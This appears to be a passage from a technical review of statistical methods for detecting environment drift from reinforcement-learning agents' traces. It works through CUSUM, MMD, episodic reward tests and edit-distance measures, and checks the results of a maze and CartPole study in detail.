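The reset at zero keeps the delay short. Without it, 10,000 steps on the old floor would bring the sum down to about −257, and getting back to zero would take about 9,000 steps on the new floor.

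A bound by the statistician Gary Lorden limits how fast any detector can be. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, state it for the sequence of an agent's states and actions. If the mean time to false alarm has to be at least $\eta$ steps, the average delay, for the least favourable moment of change, is at least about

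$$\frac{\log \eta}{I},$$

where $I$ is the divergence per step. CUSUM with a threshold of $\log\eta$ achieves this. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay in the maze is $9.21/0.0282 \approx 327$ steps, or some 40 episodes of eight moves each.

By this formula, reducing false alarms from one per 10,000 steps to one per million lengthens the delay only to about 490 steps. Slight changes in the environment take much longer to detect. If the chance of slipping rises to 0.11 on each side instead of 0.15, the divergence drops to 0.0012 nats, and the delay at one false alarm per 10,000 steps grows to about 7,500 steps.

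The formula holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and 327 steps is too pessimistic for this example. A standard approximation treats the running sum as a continuous random walk. For a threshold $b$, it gives

$$\text{mean time to false alarm} \approx \frac{e^b - b - 1}{0.026}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{b - 1 + e^{-b}}{0.028}.$$

A threshold of 5.6, well below $\log 10{,}000 = 9.21$, already gives a mean time to false alarm of about 10,000 steps. The detection delay at this threshold is about 160 steps, half what the simple formula gives.

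Both figures assume that the observer knows the old and new dynamics exactly. The divergence also depends on the policy, because the policy determines which moves occur. Banerjee and colleagues argue that an agent should therefore weigh quick detection against reward when it chooses its actions. An outside observer cannot choose the agent's actions and has to use whatever traces the agent produces.

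### When the dynamics are unknown

In practice nobody hands the observer $P_1$, and often not $P_0$ either. A detector can instead compare recent transitions directly with baseline transitions, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This starts from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two observations are, for example 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. For two distributions $F$ and $G$,

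$$\text{MMD}^2(F,G) = \mathbb E[k(X,X')] + \mathbb E[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb E[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $G$. If the distributions are the same, two draws from one of them are on average no more similar than a draw from each, and the result is zero.

For one square of the maze, let the similarity between two moves be 1 if they have the same outcome and 0 otherwise. Two moves on the old floor have the same outcome with probability $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$. The probability is 0.535 for two moves on the new floor and 0.59 for one move on each floor. So the squared MMD is $0.66 + 0.535 - 1.18 = 0.015$, and the MMD is about 0.12. Even with a perfect baseline, an estimate from 20 visits to the square on the old floor would typically be about 0.13 by chance alone, so 20 visits are too few to tell the floors apart.

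Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, build a CUSUM from this distance. At each step, their method calculates the MMD between the most recent transitions and a stored set of baseline transitions, subtracts a constant slightly larger than the value expected from chance, and adds the result to a running total, as in ordinary CUSUM. It compares pairs of successive states because a change may not affect how often the agent visits each state. For example, agents that walk clockwise and anticlockwise around a ring spend the same amount of time at each point, but their transitions are completely different.

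The method needs baseline data but no formula for the old or the new dynamics. It also relies on the Doeblin condition, which roughly means that the influence of the chain's starting state fades at a guaranteed rate. Under this condition, Chen, Tang and Gupta prove that the mean time to false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows at most in proportion to it. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, as in Lorden's bound. Users cannot work out from the proof how many steps to expect, because its constants depend on how quickly the starting state's influence fades, which is seldom known.

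The experiments offer little help with that. Chen, Tang and Gupta simulated a process with four variables and changed either the variance or the mean of its random noise after 1,000 steps. The sum rose shortly after the change in both cases, but they had first adjusted the subtracted constant until every contribution was negative on unchanged data. A simulation of random noise is also very different from a trained agent in a changed environment.

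In *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues reduce the computation by dividing the data into separate blocks and using each block in only one comparison. For $n$ steps and blocks of $m$ steps, the work grows as $mn$ instead of $m^2n$, so blocks of 50 steps reduce it by a factor of about 50. They prove the same logarithmic relation between delay and false alarms, without requiring a large threshold, and test the method on faults in electrical microgrids and solar power systems. However, the monitor can raise an alarm only at the end of a block. The constant the monitor subtracts must also be smaller than the MMD that the change will cause, so the user has to decide in advance how small a change is worth detecting.

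Both methods respond to how often each pair of states occurs, so an agent that is retrained or spends more time in another part of the maze could trigger them even if the environment hasn't drifted.

Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, published in November of that year, return to a comparison of specific old and new dynamics, but learn both from data. They train neural networks on pairs of successive states to estimate the conditional score

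$$\nabla_y \log p(y\mid x),$$

which gives the direction in which the next state $y$ would become more probable, given the present state $x$, and how steeply the log-probability rises that way. From these scores and their derivatives, the method calculates how much better the new dynamics fit each transition than the old ones, and adds up the differences as in CUSUM. It never has to calculate the probabilities themselves, which is often infeasible when a state consists of many numbers. But a gradient requires continuous states, so the method does not apply to the squares of a maze.

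It also needs examples of the changed environment before the change happens. An engineer can supply them for a foreseeable fault, such as a worn joint on a test bench, but not for an unforeseen one. The guarantees again require Doeblin's condition and have the same form: as the threshold rises, the mean time to false alarm grows at least exponentially and the delay grows about linearly. In a simulated process with ten variables, the alarm came 16 steps after the change. This was a large change, in which the random noise grew by two thirds and the rule for the average next state also changed, so the result does not show how long it would take to detect subtle drift.

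### Alarms from a score per episode

A monitor can also reduce each episode to a few numbers and track those, which doesn't require the states to be Markov or even observable. The threshold is hard to set, however, because the numbers within an episode usually depend on each other, and standard tests assume they are independent.

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a solution for rewards. They treat whole episodes as independent of each other but allow any pattern within an episode. From a reference set of recorded episodes they estimate the average reward at each time step and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the rewards vary and how they move together. Their basic test uses the weighted sum

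$$s = \mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

where $X$ is the list of observed rewards and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. If the time steps were uncorrelated, each reward would have a weight of one over its variance, so noisy steps would count for little. An unusually low sum indicates a deterioration. They prove that no test with the same false alarm rate detects more changes if the rewards follow a normal distribution and all fall by the same amount.

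To set the threshold, they use a bootstrap, which means that they draw repeatedly from the recorded data to imitate new data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set and join them into an artificial run in which nothing has changed.
2. Carry out every test that the monitor would make during this run, and note the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times.
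4. Set the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial runs would have raised an alarm.

The 5% false alarm rate then applies to a run of 30 to 50 episodes, not to a single test. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the monitor made 40 tests per episode, or 2,000 in a run of 50 episodes. At 5% per test, at least one false alarm per run would be almost certain. If runs are independent, 5% per 50 episodes amounts to about one false alarm in 1,000 episodes. In the experiments, the measured false alarm rates were close to the intended 5%, although the rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed.

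The weighting made a large difference. On Pendulum, where the agent has to keep a pendulum upright, a test of the simple average reward missed the change even when the penalty for using the motor tripled. Greenberg and Mannor's tests detected increases in this penalty in every run, usually within a few episodes. Their basic weighted test missed a change to a longer pendulum, because rewards rose slightly at the time steps with the largest weights while falling at others, but a combination of three tests detected it.

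The bootstrap accepts any statistic, and Greenberg and Mannor note that their method applies to any episodic signal. An observer without rewards could use the number of moves per episode or the edit distance from a typical trace. Greenberg and Mannor's detection results are harder to apply to such an observer. Raising the motor cost, as one of their tests does, changes the reward function and leaves no sign in a frozen agent's traces. Their tests with altered gravity, mass or pendulum length are more relevant because they change the dynamics.

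The reference set also has to be fairly large. The experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah. Lee and Shim's edit-distance study used 1,000 per condition.

### False alarms and delay in a multi-agent experiment

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) measures both false alarms and detection delays. Its detectors monitor the return, the total reward of each episode, so they too rely on a reward signal, and the agents are still learning. One agent sees the colour of a target and sends a message to the other, which has to move to the target. After 20,000 of 40,000 episodes, either the colours of the landmarks or the rule for choosing the rewarded landmark changes.

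All three detectors compare the last ten values with a sample of earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. One detector applies the test to the raw returns, and another to a moving average over eight episodes. The third, called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), applies it to a measure of how much this moving average has recently varied. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the intervals between false alarms calculated from the counts.

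| Detector | What changed | False alarms before the change | Episodes per false alarm | Delay in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Reward rule | 298.3 | 67 | 104 |
| Moving average | Colours | 300.3 | 67 | 52 |
| PPR | Reward rule | 10.7 | 1,900 | 251 |
| PPR | Colours | 8.3 | 2,400 | 262 |
| Raw returns | Reward rule | 0 | none occurred | 18,424 (one run of three) |
| Raw returns | Colours | 0.3 | 60,000 | 4,178 (one run of three) |

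The moving average's delays, which seem to be the shortest, mean very little because it raised 300 false alarms in 20,000 tests, or about one every 67 episodes. A device that raised alarms at random at that rate would also "detect" any change after 67 episodes on average. At the chosen significance level of 0.0002, the tests should have produced about four false alarms. There were probably so many more because the test assumes independent values, while neighbouring averages share seven of their eight returns.

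PPR's delays were much shorter than the intervals between its false alarms, so it was responding to the changes. The raw returns gave hardly any false alarms but missed the change in two runs out of three. In the remaining run with a new reward rule, the alarm came so late that it may have been unrelated to the change.

PPR's results also depend heavily on its settings. When Saberi Khomami and Vassileva gave recent variation less weight, the delay after the colour change fell from 262 to 142 episodes, but false alarms rose from 8 to 44. Using a moving average over ten episodes instead of eight raised the delay to 1,100, and putting the largest possible weight on recent variation made PPR miss every change. They compared these settings on the same three runs that produced the colour-change results, so PPR may do worse on new runs. But some of the false alarms may have been reactions to real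 changes in the returns, because the agents were still learning.

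## How edit distance turns traces into a drift test

Lee and Shim also reduce each episode to scores, but they calculate these from the order of the states instead of the rewards. In the maze, their method has four steps:

1. Write each trace as a sequence of symbols, one for each square the agent visits.
2. Measure the distance from each trace to a reference, which is the optimal path.
3. Collect the distances of the baseline episodes in one group and those of the recent episodes in another.
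4. Compare the two averages with Welch's t-test, and report drift if they differ significantly.

*Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019) already used edit distance between action sequences to measure how differently two agents behave. It used Levenshtein distance rather than measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence because edit distance accounts for the order of actions. For example, "right, down" and "down, right" contain the same actions in the same proportions, but they are two edits apart.

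### Counting the edits

The Levenshtein distance is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ symbols of sequence $a$ and the first $j$ symbols of sequence $b$. Then

$$D(i,j)=\begin{cases}\max(i,j) & \text{if } \min(i,j)=0,\\[4pt] \min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\end{cases} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

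In the first case, one sequence is empty, so turning it into $j$ symbols takes $j$ insertions. In the second case, the three lines stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The bracket $[a_i \neq b_j]$ is 1 if the two symbols differ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent in the maze slips down from (0,1) and makes no other slips. The policy then takes it along the second row and back to the optimal path at (1,3):

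| Position in the trace | Optimal path | After the slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 2 | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| 3 | (0,2) | (1,1) |
| 4 | (0,3) | (1,2) |
| 5 | (1,3) | (1,3) |
| 6 | (2,3) | (2,3) |
| 7 | (2,4) | (2,4) |
| 8 | (3,4) | (3,4) |

To find the distance, one fills in a table of $D(i,j)$ from the top left. Here are its entries for the first five squares of each path, with the optimal path running downwards:

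| | empty | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (0,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0,2) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0,3) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (1,3) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The value along the diagonal stays at 0 while the paths agree, rises by 1 for each of the two substitutions, and then stays at 2 because the last three squares are the same on both paths. The Levenshtein distance is therefore 2.

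Two edits mean more in a trace of eight squares than in one of several hundred steps. Lee and Shim therefore also convert the distance into a similarity, the Levenshtein ratio:

$$\frac{|a|+|b|-D}{|a|+|b|}=\frac{8+8-2}{16}=0.875,$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the sequences. The ratio is 1 for identical sequences, but two sequences of equal length with nothing in common still get 0.5, because eight substitutions are enough to replace all eight squares.

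### What the other measures add

The Damerau–Levenshtein distance, or Damerau distance for short, also allows a swap of two neighbouring symbols as a single edit. No swap helps in the example, so the distance is again 2. Lee and Shim turn it into a similarity by dividing by the length of the longer sequence:

$$1-\frac{D}{\max(|a|,|b|)}=1-\frac{2}{8}=0.75.$$

They argue that swaps are common in reinforcement learning, since a small change in the policy or the environment can reverse the order of two actions or states. This is plausible for actions, but hardly applies to the squares of a maze. In a maze coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour. Swapping two consecutive squares in the middle of a path would put squares of the same colour next to each other in the trace, and no agent can move between those in one step. Going right and then down instead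 of down and then right changes only the square in between, which is one substitution.

The statistician Matthew Jaro developed the Jaro similarity for matching census records. It counts symbols as matching if they are equal and not too far apart in the two sequences. For sequences of eight symbols, the limit is three positions. With $m$ matches, of which $t$ are out of order,

$$J=\frac13\left(\frac{m}{|a|}+\frac{m}{|b|}+\frac{m-t}{m}\right)=\frac13\left(\frac68+\frac68+\frac66\right)\approx 0.83.$$

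The Jaro–Winkler version adds a bonus for a shared beginning, giving $J + 0.1\,l\,(1-J)$, where $l$ is the number of symbols before the first difference. Here $l=2$, and the similarity rises to 0.87. An early difference therefore lowers the score more than a late one. As written, Lee and Shim's formula sets no upper limit on $l$, so it would give any two traces with the same first ten symbols a similarity of at least 1, whatever came afterwards. The usual remedy is to count at most four symbols of the shared beginning.

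The longest common subsequence is the longest list of symbols that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example it has six squares. The longest common substring allows no gaps, so it contains only the last four. Lee and Shim's formulas give these lengths as whole numbers, but their reported averages lie between 0 and 1, so they must have divided by some length. Dividing the example's two lengths by eight gives 0.75 and 0.5.

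Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets either sequence be stretched in time before the comparison:

$$W(i,j)=\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert+\min\{W(i-1,j),\;W(i,j-1),\;W(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Dynamic time warping (DTW) can pair one symbol with several in the other sequence, so waiting adds nothing to the distance. For example, an agent that slips upward from (0,1) hits the wall and stays there, so (0,1) appears twice in the trace. The Levenshtein distance to the optimal path is then 1, but the DTW distance is 0. This is useful for comparing machines that run at different speeds, but it means DTW would miss a change that only makes the agent stall more often.

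DTW also needs a distance $\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert$ between symbols, which Lee and Shim leave unspecified. If the distance is 0 for identical squares and 1 otherwise, the two paths in the example are 2 apart. If it is the number of moves between the squares, DTW pairs (0,1), (0,2) and (0,3) with the squares directly below them, for a total of 3. If the squares are numbered from 0 to 24, row by row, and the distance is the difference between the numbers, the total is 5. Lee and Shim cannot have used the 0-or-1 distance in the maze, because it never makes DTW larger than Levenshtein, and their baseline averages are 6.6 for DTW and 2.7 for Levenshtein.

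Converting a DTW distance $W$ into a similarity, $1/(1+W)$, can change the outcome of a drift test. Suppose half of the baseline traces have a distance of 0 and half a distance of 10, while all recent traces have a distance of 4. The average distance falls from 5 to 4, which suggests that the traces have moved closer to the reference. But the average similarity also falls, from 0.55 to 0.20, which suggests that they have moved farther away. The averages disagree because the conversion shifts most of the influence from traces far from the reference to traces almost identical to it.

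### Turning continuous states into symbols

Each square of the maze can serve as a symbol, but CartPole's state consists of four continuous numbers: the position and velocity of a cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole that stands on it. Exact values hardly ever recur, so without rounding almost every symbol would be different.

Lee and Shim divide the range of each variable into ten bins of equal width, numbered from 0 to 9, and combine the four bin numbers into one code:

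$$s_0+10\,s_1+100\,s_2+1000\,s_3.$$

Bins 4, 5, 5 and 6, for instance, become the symbol 6554. There are 10,000 possible symbols.

Binning introduces errors at the edges. If the pole's angle runs from −12 to 12 degrees, each of ten equal bins is 2.4 degrees wide. Angles of 0.1 and 2.3 degrees then have the same bin number, while 2.3 and 2.5 degrees have different ones. Edit distance also treats all unequal symbols alike, so it counts a state in the next bin as no closer than one at the other end of the range. Wider bins reduce these accidental differences but can hide a real change, while narrower ones leave so few matches that almost all traces look equally far apart. Lee and Shim acknowledge that the choice of bins can affect detection, and use equal widths for simplicity. Baseline and recent traces must use the same bins, or the same state could get different symbols.

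For DTW, it is better to calculate distances from the original four numbers, put on comparable scales, than from the codes, so no bins are needed. Subtracting one code from another would make a one-bin step in the pole's angular velocity count 1,000 times as much as a one-bin step in the cart's position.

### One reference path or many episodes

In the maze, Lee and Shim calculate several distances for each episode. For every square on the optimal path, they compare the rest of that path with the rest of the trace. In their description, both remainders start at the same relative position, which gives distances of 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 for the slip from (0,1). Their pseudocode instead starts both at the same square, but does not specify what to do if the trace never visits that square, as happens with (0,2) and (0,3) in the slipped trace.

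Welch's t-test then compares the average distances $\bar x_0$ (baseline) and $\bar x_1$ (recent):

$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_0}{\sqrt{s_0^2/n_0+s_1^2/n_1}}.$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations and $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers of distances. Lee and Shim chose this version of the t-test because it allows the two groups to have different variances. Suppose the average rises from 2.0 to 2.2, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups and one distance per episode. With 1,000 episodes in each group, $t$ is about 3 and the p-value about 0.003. With 100 episodes in each, $t$ is 0.94 and the p-value about 0.35, so the test would not report drift. The sign of $t$ does not matter, because drift can also bring the traces closer to the optimal path, as when a floor becomes less slippery.

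CartPole has no single optimal path to use as a reference, so Lee and Shim compare the episodes with each other. They measure the distances between episodes within the old set, within the new set, and across the two sets. They then use Welch's test to compare the cross-set distances with the pooled within-set distances. If nothing has changed, an old episode should on average be as far from a new one as from another old one.

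Taken literally, the pseudocode also compares each episode with itself, which always gives a distance of zero. With 20 episodes per set, one in 20 of the distances within a set would be such a zero. This would make the average distance within the sets 5% too small and suggest drift where there is none. Leaving out these comparisons solves the problem.

### Changes that cancel out

A distance from one reference path measures how far a trace strayed but not in which direction, so opposite changes in the environment can cancel each other out.

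On (0,3), the optimal policy tries to move down. If the agent slips left, it lands on (0,2), returns to (0,3) and continues as planned, so the trace has two extra squares and a Levenshtein distance of 2. If it slips right, it lands on (0,4) and goes straight down the last column to the goal. This replaces (1,3) and (2,3) with (0,4) and (1,4), so the distance is also 2. If the probability of slipping left on this square rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and slips to the right stop, the average distance between whole traces and the optimal path does not change among episodes with no other slips.

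Counting visits would easily reveal this change, because about 80 of 1,000 baseline episodes pass through (0,4) and none would afterwards. Some of Lee and Shim's other scores could also help. For example, the Damerau similarity is 0.80 after a slip to the left and 0.75 after a slip to the right, because the left-hand detour makes the trace longer. The cancellation also depends on the square, since on (1,3) a slip to the left has a distance of 2 and a slip to the right has a distance of only 1.

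The CartPole design is less prone to this problem. Applied to the same change on (0,3), it would also compare left-hand detours with right-hand ones, which are four edits apart. For episodes that reach this square and slip there at most once, the average distance is 0.72 within the old set, 0.64 within the new one and 0.72 across the two. The distance across the sets is larger than the average within them, 0.68, but it would take many episodes to detect such a small difference.

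A theorem supports this design for ordinary geometric distances. Rizzo and Székely (2010), in *DISCO analysis*, consider the quantity

$$2\,\mathbb E[d(X,Y)]-\mathbb E[d(X,X')]-\mathbb E[d(Y,Y')],$$

where $d$ is the distance. This is the formula for the squared MMD, with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. If $d$ is the straight-line distance between points, the quantity is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

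The theorem does not extend to edit distance. Suppose the old environment produces the traces AB and BA equally often, and the new one produces A and ABA equally often. Every old trace is one edit from every new one, so the average distance between the sets is 1. Two traces from the same environment are identical half the time and two edits apart otherwise, so their average distance is also 1. The quantity is therefore zero, even though the environments have no trace in common. Taking the square root of each distance before averaging would detect this change, because the average within each set would fall to 0.71 while the average between them stayed at 1. Such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, but it shows that equal average distances do not prove that nothing has changed.

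### Many distances from few episodes

Welch's test is a t-test, and t-tests assume independent observations (University of Virginia Library, *Testing for Significance with Permutation-based Methods*). Lee and Shim's distances are not independent. In the maze, a single slip affects several of the eight distances from the same episode. A thousand episodes give up to 8,000 distances, but these contain much less information than 8,000 separate episodes would.

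In the extreme case where all eight distances from an episode are equal, the test would underestimate the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$, and the false alarm rate would be 49% instead of 5%. The real distances overlap only partly, so the true rate should be lower. The simplest solution is to average the eight distances first and give Welch's test one number per episode.

This does not work in CartPole, where each distance compares two episodes. Two sets of 100 episodes give 10,000 distances between the sets, but these all come from only 200 episodes. One unusual episode, in which the pole falls over early, affects 100 of these distances, and Welch's test would count them as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

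A permutation test avoids the problem by shuffling whole episodes between the sets. If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which episodes carry the label "old" and which "new". An episode that changes sets takes all its distances with it, so the shuffled data have the same dependence as the real data. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of episodes.
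2. Calculate a statistic $F$ that compares the distances across the sets with those within them.
3. Shuffle the labels of the episodes at random and calculate $F$ again. Repeat this $R$ times.
4. Calculate the p-value as

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with } F \text{ at least as large as the original}}{R+1}.$$

Rizzo and Székely give this formula and cite advice that 99 to 999 shuffles are enough. For two sets of $n_0$ and $n_1$ episodes, with $N$ episodes in total, their statistic is

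$$F=\frac{n_0n_1\,(2g_{01}-g_{00}-g_{11})/N}{(n_0g_{00}+n_1g_{11})/(N-2)},$$

where $g_{01}$ is the average distance across the sets, and $g_{00}$ and $g_{11}$ are the averages within them. These averages include the zero distance from each episode to itself. This does no harm here, because the shuffled sets include the same zeros.

For example, suppose four old episodes all follow the optimal path and four new ones all follow the path with the slip from (0,1). There are 70 ways to divide eight episodes into two labelled sets of four. Only the original division and the same division with its labels swapped separate the two paths completely, so the p-value over all divisions is $2/70$, or 0.029. With three episodes in each set, the p-value could not fall below $2/20$, or 0.1, however different the traces were.

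The shuffles require no new edit distances. *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (2024) describes an algorithm that calculates the distances once and then shuffles only the indexes that assign observations to sets. The distances also do not have to be geometric. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) applies a similar test, PERMANOVA, to a non-Euclidean measure of difference between cytometry samples. However, PERMANOVA squares the distances. Rizzo and Székely prove that with squared Euclidean distances the statistic responds only to differences between means, so unsquared distances are the safer choice for drift detection.

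Social scientists have long had tests of this kind for sequences of states. Studer et al. (2011), in *Discrepancy Analysis of State Sequences*, developed a framework based on distances between pairs of sequences, with permutation tests for differences between groups. Its pseudo-$R^2$ measures how strongly the sequences are associated with the groups. A drift monitor could use it to judge the size of a change, since with enough episodes even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The framework also includes a test of whether one group of sequences varies more than another.

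Shuffling episodes is valid only if the episodes are independent. If a robot's battery runs down over a day, neighbouring episodes will resemble each other, and the observer should shuffle whole days instead. Shuffling also cannot distinguish drift from retraining. In the CartPole experiment, Lee and Shim train a new neural network for each value of gravity or pole length, and two networks can behave differently even after training in identical conditions. In a drift test, the same frozen agent therefore has to produce both sets of traces.

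## The maze and CartPole experiments with edit distance

Lee and Shim tried ten measures of this kind on the maze and on CartPole. In the maze, they recorded 1,000 episodes per condition and added random noise to the transition probabilities at four levels, from 0.1 to 0.4. They did this for both the deterministic policy and the stochastic one, a softmax policy that favours actions with higher values, which gave eight cases with drift.

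In CartPole, they raised gravity from 3.0 to 4.4 in steps of 0.2 (the usual setting is 9.8). In a separate series, they lengthened the pole from 0.5 to 1.9, also in steps of 0.2. They compared each setting with the next one up, which makes 14 cases with drift. These are the results they report:

| Measure | Maze: detected, out of 8 | Maze: F1 | CartPole: detected, out of 14 | CartPole: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
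| DTW similarity | 8 | 1.00 | 14 | 1.00 |
| Damerau similarity | 7 | 0.93 | 14 | 1.00 |
| Levenshtein ratio | 8 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Jaro–Winkler | 8 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Longest common substring | 7 | 0.93 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Longest common subsequence | 6 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.88 |
| DTW distance | 6 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.88 |
| Damerau distance | 7 | 0.93 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Levenshtein distance | 7 | 0.93 | 8 | 0.73 |
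| Jaro | 5 | 0.77 | 9 | 0.78 |

Only DTW similarity detected every change in both experiments. Jaro had the lowest recall in the maze (0.625), and the Levenshtein distance had the lowest in CartPole (0.571). Lee and Shim report a single false alarm, by the longest common substring in CartPole.

Two of the CartPole rows contain mistakes. The 11 detections by the longest common subsequence include a change of pole length with a p-value of 0.51, so the correct number is 10 and the F1 is 0.83. The counts for the longest common substring add up to 13 cases with drift and 15 without, instead of 14 of each, and its F1 should be 0.80. Neither correction affects the leading measures.

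The treatment of swaps does not seem to explain the success of the Damerau measure, although Lee and Shim attribute it to that. In their results at a gravity of 3.0, the average Damerau distance is 252.2 and the average Levenshtein distance is 252.6, so swaps made almost no difference. Converting distances to similarities helped much more, raising the number of detections in CartPole from 9 to 14 for Damerau, from 8 to 12 for Levenshtein and from 11 to 14 for DTW. For Damerau and Levenshtein, the conversion probably helped because it divides by the length of the traces. CartPole episodes vary greatly in length, which makes the raw distances noisy.

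### A different floor for every test

To create drift in the maze, Lee and Shim add a random number to the probability of each possible outcome of each action, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and Lee and Shim define the noise level as its variance. A level of 0.1 would then mean a standard deviation of 0.32, and a slip probability of 0.1 would fall below zero 38% of the time. They do not explain how they handle negative probabilities. The noise level may really be the standard deviation. Even then, a level of 0.1 changes the odds on a typical square about as much as lowering the chance of an intended move from 0.8 to 0.7, so the maze experiment did not test slight drift.

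Lee and Shim expect more noise to push the traces farther from the optimal path. The average Levenshtein distances with the deterministic policy do not follow this pattern:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 2.65 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 3.05 | 2.73 |

At a noise level of 0.2, the traces were closer to the optimal path than on the original floor, and at 0.4 their distance from it was almost back to its original value. This is probably because random noise makes some squares more slippery and others less so. If the squares along the optimal path become less slippery, the agent keeps to the path more often. Welch's test can still detect such a change, but the average distance is a poor guide to how much the environment has changed.

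The measures also seem to have been tested on different floors. The Damerau distance between two traces can never exceed the Levenshtein distance, because it allows the same edits plus swaps. Yet at a noise level of 0.2, the Damerau distance averages 2.75 and the Levenshtein distance 2.19. Jaro–Winkler adds a bonus to the Jaro similarity, so it cannot be lower for the same traces, but at a noise level of 0.4 it averages 0.61, compared with 0.78 for Jaro. Chance variation among 1,000 episodes is far too small to explain these gaps, so Lee and Shim must have drawn new noise for at least some of the measures.

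This undermines the ranking in the maze. With the deterministic policy at a noise level of 0.1, Jaro–Winkler detected a change and Jaro missed one, but Jaro may have been tested on a floor that differed less from the original. A fair comparison would test all ten measures on the same traces and repeat the test on many random floors at each noise level. The share of floors on which a measure raised an alarm would estimate its recall at that level.

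### How much the absence of false alarms proves

For each measure, Lee and Shim report no false alarms in ten maze tests without drift. If a detector's true false alarm rate is $\alpha$, the probability of no false alarm in ten independent tests is $(1-\alpha)^{10}$, which is about 5% when $\alpha$ is 0.26. So at 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 26%. For the 14 tests in CartPole, the limit is about 19%.

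Their tables contain fewer tests than that. For each measure in the maze without drift, they give one p-value for the deterministic policy and two for the softmax policy. In CartPole, they give one at a gravity of 3.0 and one at a pole length of 0.5. No false alarms in three tests would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 63%.

Pooling the measures gives a tighter upper limit on the false alarm rate. The maze tables contain 30 p-values for tests without drift, all above 0.05. If these were independent, the average false alarm rate would probably be below 10%. Some of the measures may have been computed from the same traces, which would make the limit looser.

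The two sets of traces in the deterministic test without drift appear to be halves of the baseline sample used in the drift tests. Their average Levenshtein distances are 2.6420 and 2.6678, and the midpoint, 2.6549, equals the baseline average in the drift tests. The same is true of all ten measures, apart from rounding. The sample sizes also fit, since the means, spreads and p-values imply roughly 5,000 distances per set in the drift tests and about 2,500 in the test without drift. This calculation assumes that the columns labelled as standard deviations contain variances. If they contained standard deviations, it would give about 260 distances per set for one measure and nearly 97,000 for another.

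Comparing two halves of one sample is a valid test if the episodes are independent. In practice, though, an observer has to compare new traces with a baseline recorded earlier, and splitting one sample doesn't test whether two separate recordings of the same environment would match.

With the softmax policy, they did not match. Lee and Shim describe the unchanged maze twice, once as the baseline for the drift tests and once in the test without drift:

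| Measure, softmax policy | Unchanged maze, drift tests | Unchanged maze, test without drift | Averages at noise 0.1 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damerau similarity | 0.255 | 0.400 | 0.219 to 0.331 |
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.474 | 0.343 | 0.411 to 0.488 |
| DTW distance | 9.32 | 4.86 | 6.99 to 9.11 |
| DTW similarity | 0.164 | 0.221 | 0.170 to 0.233 |

The two unchanged mazes differ by 0.145 in Damerau similarity, which is more than the whole range of values under drift. An observer who used one recording as the baseline for the other would report severe drift, although supposedly nothing had changed.

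The set-up must have been different, perhaps in the temperature of the softmax policy, which controls how random the policy is. Lee and Shim illustrate the policy with a temperature of 1. At that temperature, their values for the maze would make the agent on (1,1) try to move right on 26% of visits and left on 24%. An agent this random would typically need dozens of moves to reach the goal, and every extra square in its trace requires at least one edit, so the average Levenshtein distance of 3.2 is much too small. They probably used a lower temperature or shortened the traces, but they mention neither.

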